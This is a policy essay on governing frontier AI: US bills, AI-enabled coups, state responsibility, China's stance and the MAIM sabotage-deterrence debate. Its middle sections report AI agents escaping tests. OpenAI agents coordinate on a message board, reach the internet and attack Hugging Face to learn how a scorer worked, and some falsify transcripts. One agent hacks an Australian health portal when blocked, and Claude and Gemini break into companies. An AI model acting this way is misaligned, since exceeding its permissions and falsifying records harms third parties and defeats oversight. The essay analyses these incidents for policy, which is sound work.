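The US government can already stop a release within days, without any law written for AI. Members of both parties understandably questioned the legal basis. Export controls are a crude kind of licence, with no published standard that a company could meet in advance. They also make the government seem mainly concerned with which foreigners get the model, even when part of the problem is a technical flaw.

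### The bills before Congress

For now, the government relies mostly on persuasion. In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that provides for internal and external safety audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The House version of a binding system began with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) summarises it and several other proposals. Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the new version with two other major proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three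 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but none is law.

| Proposal | Who could stop a deployment | How |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Commerce Secretary | By suspending or restricting development when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The federal government | By blocking a dangerous model, though the bill sets no binding safety standards |
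| MONITOR Act | The federal government | By refusing the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The federal government | By blocking a dangerous model, with the help of evaluators inside the companies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer | By using the shutdown methods that the bill would require it to maintain |
| Proposed ban on superintelligence | Congress, in advance | By outlawing development and deployment permanently |

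Unlike the other bills, the MONITOR Act would keep an advanced model unreleased until officials approved it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could go ahead unless officials intervened. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, supported the July bill but wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent. That seems right, since a model that can copy itself or attack a network may leave very little time to act once a catastrophe is imminent.

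Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the ban. Their definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match human cognitive performance, so the ban would also prohibit AGI.

Controls on release leave a large gap, because a company could use an unreleased model to speed up its research or break into other people's networks. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to closing this gap, because its evaluators would work inside the company and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is more than twice China's current lag behind the United States.

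Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto whatever they pass. He wrote in September that the only protection needed from runaway AI was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*.

### Control by a company or by a faction

A company that answered to nobody could use a superintelligence to ruin competitors, manipulate elections or attack a foreign state. The victim would probably blame the government of the country where the data centres were, and might retaliate against people who had no say in what the company did. Today a chief executive needs staff, customers, electricity and the tolerance of the courts. An AI that could do the staff's work would remove the first of these restraints early on. That restraint may be the most important, because employees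 are the most likely to notice and report wrongdoing.

Government control would shift the danger from the company to the government's leaders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. A leader with AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would depend much less on their cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways a leader could seize power with AI: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties planted by an insider, and a small group's exclusive access to the strongest systems. A company's executives could use the last two as easily as a president could.

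Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are relevant to this danger because a faction would need both to rule without public consent. The Pentagon replies that it asked only for lawful uses, and a coup is not lawful. But someone has to judge at the time whether a use is lawful. Human soldiers can refuse a plainly illegal order, while a model trained to accept its user's word that the order is legal would carry it out. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, but under the appeals court's ruling, the Pentagon has grounds to exclude a supplier that trains its model to refuse official requests.

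The majority also made a serious argument about democracy. Katsas wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the risk of a model that refuses to fight against the risk of one that picks the wrong targets. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Musk. But this argument depends on elections and courts continuing to work, and a faction that controlled a superintelligence might be able to weaken both.

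Congress could settle much of this by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. Neither a company nor a cabinet secretary would then set those limits alone, and developers could train their models to obey a public rule instead of a private policy. The major bills deal mainly with what AI systems companies may build and release, and much less with how a president may use them.

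Foreign governments also benefit from these domestic checks. A president who needs money from Congress and obedience from thousands of officers cannot easily launch a surprise attack, and some of those people might leak the plan. If a small group could order machines to attack instead, its rivals would have less warning and less reason to believe its promises.

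## How other governments might react

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program that could only play the board game Go, beat the world champion, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had built the program. Chinese military researchers still saw it as a sign of American strength. A 2025 study by Xiao, which Patell and Guest quote, found that they consistently treated private firms' abilities as an extension of the state's.

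This is the best direct evidence of how a rival might classify a company's AI, though it concerns military researchers and not the leaders who would decide how to respond. The US government takes a similar view of Chinese companies. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove technology made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from their systems, according to an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that criticized the order.

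Patell and Guest point out that foreign governments might believe American companies have close links to the state even if few existed. Many do exist, including the Pentagon's agreements with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

Suppose a Chinese ministry found an American company's AI in its network and Washington denied any involvement. The denial would do little to convince Chinese officials, because the US government would issue it whether or not it was true. To prove it, Washington might have to show Chinese investigators the company's logs and its own secret contracts. Chinese officials also remember Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which revealed how much data the NSA was collecting from American technology companies. They may also assume that the American system works like their own, in which a 2017 law requires companies to support state intelligence work. The denial could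 also be sincere but wrong if the company did not yet know what its AI had done.

### What international law says

A state is not normally responsible under international law for what private companies do. The UN's International Law Commission set out the exceptions in 2001, and courts generally follow them. A company's act counts as the state's if the company was exercising governmental powers granted by law, as a private prison operator does, or if it acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state can also become responsible afterwards by adopting the act as its own.

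In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had armed, trained and paid the rebels, but it had not directed the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, the United States is not responsible for Anthropic's tests just because the Pentagon buys Claude, but it would be if an NSA officer chose the targets. A state is also responsible for its own agencies even when they exceed their orders, so a government that took over an AI laboratory would be responsible for the laboratory's accidents.

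Lawyers disagree about whether these rules still work when nobody ordered the AI's actions. The legal scholar Jaemin Lee considers the question unsettled, because responsibility depends on control and a sufficiently autonomous system may escape it. An article in Verfassungsblog (2024), a German website on constitutional law, argues that the existing rules can cover such systems. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* adds that a state may be at fault earlier, if it fails to ensure during development or purchase that a military system will comply with the law. The case for responsibility seems stronger, since a state could otherwise escape blame by giving its machines more autonomy.

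Even when a company acts alone, its home state has a duty not to knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. In a case that ended in 1941, a tribunal made Canada pay for damage that fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had done to farmland in Washington State. A government that took reasonable precautions has not broken this duty just because they failed. For computer networks, UN members have endorsed the duty as a voluntary norm, but some, including Britain, doubt that it is yet a binding rule.

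The right to use force is much narrower. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a cyberattack can qualify if its effects resemble those of bombs or missiles, such as deaths or wrecked power stations. Stealing data does not qualify. Many governments also accept that a state may act just before an attack lands. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces burned in 1837 because private sympathisers were using it to supply rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

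An unfinished AI model would not meet that test. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak, which also targeted a future threat. The table applies these rules to simple cases.

| Case | Is it the home state's act? | Could the victim lawfully use force? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's AI escapes from a test and copies a foreign firm's data | No | No |
| An AI that a government agency is testing does the same | Probably | No |
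| A company shuts down a foreign power grid on its government's orders, and many people die | Yes | Probably |
| A company does this on its own initiative | No, though the state may have failed in its duty of care | Disputed |
| A company is training a model that might be able to do this next year | No | No |

The fourth case is disputed because some governments, including the United States, claim a right to strike private attackers in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. The United States would find it awkward to reject that argument if another country used it to justify attacking an American company. Under these rules, a frightened government would also be tempted to use sabotage that falls short of an armed attack. The Security Council could not punish the United States or China for breaking the rules, since both have a veto.

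### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some were impossible. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents could all fetch software from the same internal server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how they left messages for one another there and exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet.

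METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board, but they wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some recognised that this was outside their task but continued.

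The agents gained control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers by using login details that people had left exposed on the internet, together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. The damage was small, and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

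When Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, the company had reported the break-in to the police but still didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI says that one of its own security alerts led it to investigate on 19 July, that it found the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and that it publicly admitted its role on 21 July. The Los Angeles Times reported instead that Hugging Face had alerted OpenAI. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and Beijing had asked Washington about the attack on 16 July, American officials could have honestly said that they knew of no American involvement, but OpenAI's admission five days later would have made them look like liars.

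In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of this activity. Under the duty of care, a foreign government would want to know whether American officials had also heard about it. It might also distrust the records, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

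In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. He is probably right, but OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the attack is only indirect evidence of how foreign governments would react.

### Australia and the other test escapes

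The Australian case was a more direct test. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent found a way to run commands on the server, then read some internal files and created a small test file. It does not seem to have reached any patient records. The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

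OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and officials worried OpenAI might announce it before they were ready.

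Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed break-ins that had also happened during tests. An outside partner had built Anthropic's tests and told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations. The count later rose to four. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts and found no other break-ins as serious.

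The partner was Irregular, an Israeli company that had also run the May test in which Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, also blames that incident on a misconfiguration. Gemini's task was to steal information from fictional companies that shared their names with real ones. It guessed a password in one case and found working passwords online in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time. Meta said its own incident involved no sophisticated attack, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*.

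A victim's government might struggle to decide whom to blame for such a break-in, since an American company had made the model and an Israeli one had set up the faulty test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which the British government was more directly involved. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Because the institute is part of the British government, a foreign victim would have a better legal case against Britain than Australia has against the United States.

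### How Australia and Europe responded

Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach while in New York for the UN General Assembly. He called it "obviously unacceptable" and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) reports that he also warned of legal consequences. His government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with the help of the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic spy agency. It now plans an AI safety law for 2027. But Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, told the public that the impact had been "relatively minor".

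The European Union has also treated the break-ins as a matter for regulators. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official replied that the act applies once a model gets out and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

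KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the European Commission received the latest replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. It could fine each company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. Officially, it has only requested information. Formal proceedings could cause trouble with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

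These mild reactions are only partly reassuring, because Australia and most EU members are American allies, the damage was slight, and the companies eventually confessed. A hostile government that found an unexplained intruder in a military network would have none of these reasons to stay calm.

### China's position

Chinese officials have used the incidents to criticise the United States, but they also seem worried about AI itself. In September 2026 China's spy chief, the head of the Ministry of State Security, published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the warning matched private thinking inside Xi Jinping's government. In a speech in July, Xi had named loss of control over technology as a risk. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion",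 in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

The Foreign Ministry has been more combative. When Americans were arguing about AI safety in September, its spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The *Global Times* article, by an academic at Fudan University in Shanghai, combines the two attitudes. It attributes American policy to "hegemonic anxiety", which leads Washington to treat any narrowing of its lead as a threat, and warns that arms control language could disguise an attempt to lock in American superiority. But it says the danger in the OpenAI incident does not depend on a company's nationality, and it proposes cooperation on reporting incidents, testing whether agents exceed their permissions, communicating in emergencies, and keeping humans in control of critical systems.

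Some of this may be tactical. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, told the Los Angeles Times that the Communist Party would certainly dislike an uncontrollable AI, but that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, especially while it is behind. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks that Beijing has become more willing to talk as it appears to fall behind. The two views are compatible, because a government can sincerely fear a technology and also want an agreement that slows down its rival. (The US Treasury Secretary has said that Washington wants to work with Beijing on a system for disclosing serious incidents, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*.)

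China's response to an American superintelligence would also depend on whether its leaders think AGI is worth pursuing. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. They want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and government offices, though companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI. American Affairs describes an influential Chinese view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that power goes to those who find new uses for it. As RAND's Karl Mueller suggested, leaders who think this way may be content to let the United States reach AGI first.

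Johnson (2025), in a China Brief article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, traces the Chinese state's interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI) to its 2017 national AI plan, which called for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". That phrase is weak evidence, because engineers also use it for any model that copes well with unfamiliar data. The armed forces have certainly considered AGI. *PLA Daily Translation* presents a full-page article on AGI and warfare that the Chinese military's newspaper published in January 2025.

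CNAS calls China's approach "messy" and finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI the way it guides Silicon Valley. This seems the fairest reading of the evidence, but it offers little reassurance, because Chinese leaders could fear what the United States might do with AGI even if they do not want it themselves.

### What allies and middle powers can do

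Countries such as Australia, Japan and the Netherlands have no realistic prospect of building the strongest AI, but they would have to live with the consequences if the United States or China did. Their simplest option is to seek access to the leading country's models, but they could lose that access at any time, as users of Mythos did in June. A country might get better terms by offering land and electricity for the leader's data centres, though the leader's rivals could then target those data centres.

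China offers other governments an alternative to American AI. In *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Graham Webster of Stanford University notes that anyone can run China's open models on their own computers, without the developer's permission or observation. Hugging Face did this in July to investigate the hack, because the safeguards on American models blocked its analysis. It used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and the intruder turned out to be American. Webster doubts that China will always release its best models, since Beijing might decide that one was too dangerous to share.

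Most countries cannot afford to build a rival to the leading models. In April, Chan put the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, more than ten times Australia's defence budget. A government can adapt an open model much more cheaply, as developers from Japan to Africa already do. This would keep public services running if an American company cut off their access. But it would do little against a superintelligence, because open models are months behind the best closed ones.

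Countries have more influence when they act together. The EU can threaten to restrict access to its market of about 450 million people, and AI companies want things from smaller countries too. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic asked Australia to reconsider its ban on training their models on the country's creative works. Washington would find shared demands, such as prompt notice of any break-in, harder to punish than one country's complaint. Demands like this would also burden the companies much less than a demand to stop developing AI.

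Other governments would exert the most pressure by denying the leader something it needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. The United States has used this dependence against China by persuading the Netherlands to block sales of the machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could threaten to cut off American companies in the same way. But Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter an invasion, and the Netherlands relies on NATO, so neither is likely to try unless it fears American AI more than losing American protection.

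China's experience also suggests that such measures work slowly and encourage the target to become self-sufficient. Chan told the committee that export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the short term, but that Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of their home market for AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia alone had supplied at least 90 per cent before 2023. A cut-off would not disable chips already running. If an American company were six months from superintelligence, stopping sales of new chipmaking machines would probably come years too late.

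## Threatening sabotage to keep rivals from superintelligence

A government that could not wait for a chip boycott to take effect might turn to sabotage, the quicker option that strategists have discussed most. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any project that sought sole control of superintelligence. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in retaliation.

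The argument is that a country behind in the race to build superintelligence has reason to stop the leader's project whichever outcome it expects. If the leader controls the superintelligence it builds, the follower will be at the leader's mercy, and if the leader loses control, the AI may endanger everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the follower would also have the means to stop the project. Training the strongest models takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and most AI laboratories guard their secrets badly.

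The paper arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then covertly interfere with a model's training or openly attack the developer's computers. The next step up is physical attacks on data centres, and the last is broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side several chances to back down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, adds that the attacker may also have to try the milder methods to find out whether they work.

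Hendrycks and his co-authors describe MAIM as the default condition because its simplest form needs no treaty. Great powers already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect them to use these abilities against any AI project that frightens them enough. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts that MAIM will become the default regime as governments recognize the possibility.

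They also recommend it. Delaney distinguishes the prediction from the recommendation. The prediction is that threats of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone, and the recommendation rests on the view that slow, joint progress under such threats is the safest path. Someone could expect a great deal of sabotage and still think governments should try to prevent it.

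### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them, including a clear trigger and an identifiable attacker, and may lack the other three. The table shows the main differences.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a rival's AI project has become too dangerous |
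| What the response destroys | The attacker's cities and armed forces | The project, at least to begin with |
| When the response has to come | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What keeps the threat believable | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that remain vulnerable |
| Whether the victim must know who attacked | Yes, in order to retaliate | Disputed |

The most important difference is timing. A president who receives a doubtful warning of a nuclear attack can wait, because the country's missile submarines would survive the attack. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may lose its chance to stop a rival, since a finished superintelligence could probably block any sabotage. If the threat alone does not stop the rival, the government has to carry it out before the rival finishes.

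Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference. They reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call this pre-emption, but in Gray's terms it is prevention. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

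The comparison with Iran is more accurate than the comparison with MAD, but less encouraging. MAD has succeeded because nobody has had to carry out the threat, whereas Iran kept enriching uranium despite years of threats and sabotage, and the threats ended in bombing.

For MAIM to keep the peace, four things have to be true:

- Each side can see roughly how far the other's AI projects have got.
- Both have a similar idea of what would bring on an attack.
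- The attacker can disable the project, and the target knows it.
- Both sides can stop an exchange of attacks before it becomes a general war.

### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks the first condition is the weakest. As he notes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), spies can count chips and data centres far more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for an intelligence agency to follow, and at many laboratories at once. A spy who can monitor a laboratory can usually steal from it too, and the victim cannot tell which the spy came to do.

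Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. A country that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information that made its AI look weaker than it was.

Better analysis can reduce both missed projects and false alarms, but with any given intelligence, reducing one increases the other. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival has begun a dangerous project. An agency detects 90 per cent of dangerous projects, but raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. Real alarms then occur in 4.5 per cent of years and false ones in 9.5 per cent, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. If the agency demanded much stronger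 evidence, it might cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent. Nearly three in four alarms would then be real, but the agency might detect only half of the dangerous projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a government that has announced a policy of sabotage, prepared the attacks and staked its reputation on them is more likely to act on a false alarm than one that has not. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made this objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes their conclusion that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

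For the longer term, the defenders propose inspections. A state that can threaten sabotage can demand to see what its rival is doing, and two states that can hurt each other may both prefer inspections to constant alarm. MIRI finds this circular, because the state needs information to know when to make the threat and needs the threat to get the information. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be blackmail on a scale MIRI considers unprecedented. The problem may be less severe in practice, since ordinary spying might reveal enough to justify demanding an inspection even if it did not justify an attack.

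### What would bring on an attack

Hendrycks and his co-authors would treat an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, as the clearest reason for sabotage. It is the most plausible way for a small lead to become a very large one, and a plausible way to lose control of the AI systems.

A developer could approach this line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Its AI might write the code this year, choose some of the experiments next year and check the results the year after. A laboratory that trains a model to program better for paying customers is also training a better AI researcher, whether or not it means to. Because developers can improve a model considerably after training it, even they cannot predict exactly what it will be able to do.

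MIRI also thinks the line comes too late. If recursion led to superintelligence within days or weeks, as some researchers consider possible, rivals would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the process at months to years. If it were faster, they say, governments could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line. MIRI would start with an earlier line, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other countries could monitor these much more easily, but drawing the line there would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI that MAIM is meant to preserve.

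Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how severe the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody has specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would not respond.

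These examples show that a vague threat can work, but they involve acts that both sides recognise when they happen. A blackout is obvious, but a laboratory may not notice when its AI begins doing most of the research. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term means too little to shape a rival's expectations.

The American nuclear threat is also a problem for MAIM, because if it deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 version, in the first Trump administration's nuclear policy, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage American AI by cyberattack.

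Another problem is attribution, the victim's ability to work out who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a developer whoever the saboteur is. They also say that if other communication fails, early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Each claim is true of some attacks, but it is hard to see how a single attack could both stay anonymous and send a clear warning. A developer that doesn't know who ruined its training run or why can't tell what it is supposed to stop doing. If the saboteur explains itself, it gives up the deniability that made sabotage safer than a missile strike.

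### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Most sabotage would probably only delay development. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence that MIRI describes, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. The author had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped development altogether, though he admits the sample was small.

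Sabotage can be useful without destroying anything. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argued that stealing a model counts as sabotage because it closes the gap between rivals. Delaney suggests that an attacker could tamper with a model, or merely claim to have. The owner might then be afraid to use it for anything important, including war.

The RAND paper asks why a state would give up its project to avoid losing it. If the worst that sabotage can do is end the project, a state that stops voluntarily ends up about as badly off as one that is caught. Suppose superintelligence would be worth V to the state that built it, the project costs K, and sabotage has a probability q of stopping it. If holding back is worth nothing, the state gains on average by racing as long as (1 − q)V is more than K. When V is 20 times K, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 per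 cent of the time for the state to lose on average by racing.

A threat of further punishment changes the result a great deal. If the state whose project failed would also suffer damage P, racing becomes a bad bet once q exceeds (V − K)/(V + P). With V at 20, K at 1 and P at 20, the sabotage has to work only about 48 per cent of the time. This explains MIRI's worry that MAIM would drift from deterrence by denial, in which the attacker makes the project fail, to deterrence by punishment, in which it hurts the country in other ways. Punishment makes up for unreliable sabotage, but it also brings the two sides much closer to war. (The calculation treats leaders as willing to gamble whenever the average outcome is favourable. Cautious leaders would hold back sooner, while leaders who expected their rival to build superintelligence anyway would hold back later, because stopping would be worth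 less than nothing to them.)

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Protecting a project costs money and slows it down. A state that continued despite repeated sabotage and refused both inspections and negotiations would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures. They also argue that the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Blocking chip supplies is probably a better answer to RAND's point about the hundreds of possible targets than attacking data centres, although chips already installed would keep working.

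The RAND paper also warns that the threat could encourage haste. A state that finished its superintelligence before the attack came could then prevent the attack, so each side would have an incentive to hurry through the stage when it was most exposed. Developers would also most need time at that stage to check that they could control the system.

### Keeping an attack limited

A laboratory's defences affect how violent an attack would have to be. If a laboratory protects its computers so well that no foreign agency can break in, a frightened rival loses its less violent options and has to choose between doing nothing and bombing the data centre. Delaney therefore observes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race might not want laboratories to reach "level 5" security, the standard intended to stop the most capable states. The original proposal recommends building data centres in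 remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

This advice is risky because a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter may also be open to Russia, North Korea or a well-organised criminal group, any of which might steal the model instead of damaging it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, also calls for keeping powerful AI away from terrorists, which requires good security. Meeting both aims would take a defence that stops thieves but leaves projects exposed to great powers, and it is not obvious that anyone can build one.

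RAND's researchers instead recommend an AI industry that could survive an attack, so that nobody would gain by attacking. Frelinger and Mueller call this strategy "rideout", a term from nuclear planning, where a force that can survive a first strike has no need to fire in haste. Mazarr combines such resilience with mutual promises of restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think that rivals would panic if they were locked out of a hidden, heavily protected project. Both views are reasonable, and the better policy probably depends on how threatening the project seems. A rival that expects to catch up can tolerate a well-defended data centre, but one that expects to lose its independence may see the defences as a sign that it is running out of time to act.

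Wildeford and Delaney consider a more aggressive alternative for the United States, in which it would protect its data centres, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear understandings between the two sides. It would keep an American victory possible, which is what China would fear.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would attack in ways that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working as predicted. They also imply a 17 per cent chance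 that China attacks a fellow nuclear power and the United States does not back down, or about two such failures for every three successes. The percentages are one researcher's guesses, but they illustrate that MAIM can fail by starting a war as well as by letting someone win the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. An agreement between the United States and China about acceptable sabotage would not bind Russia, and a victim that could not identify its attacker might retaliate against the wrong country.

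### Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres

Data centres became military targets before anyone had built a superintelligence. On 1 March 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The attacks damaged buildings and cut power. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company.

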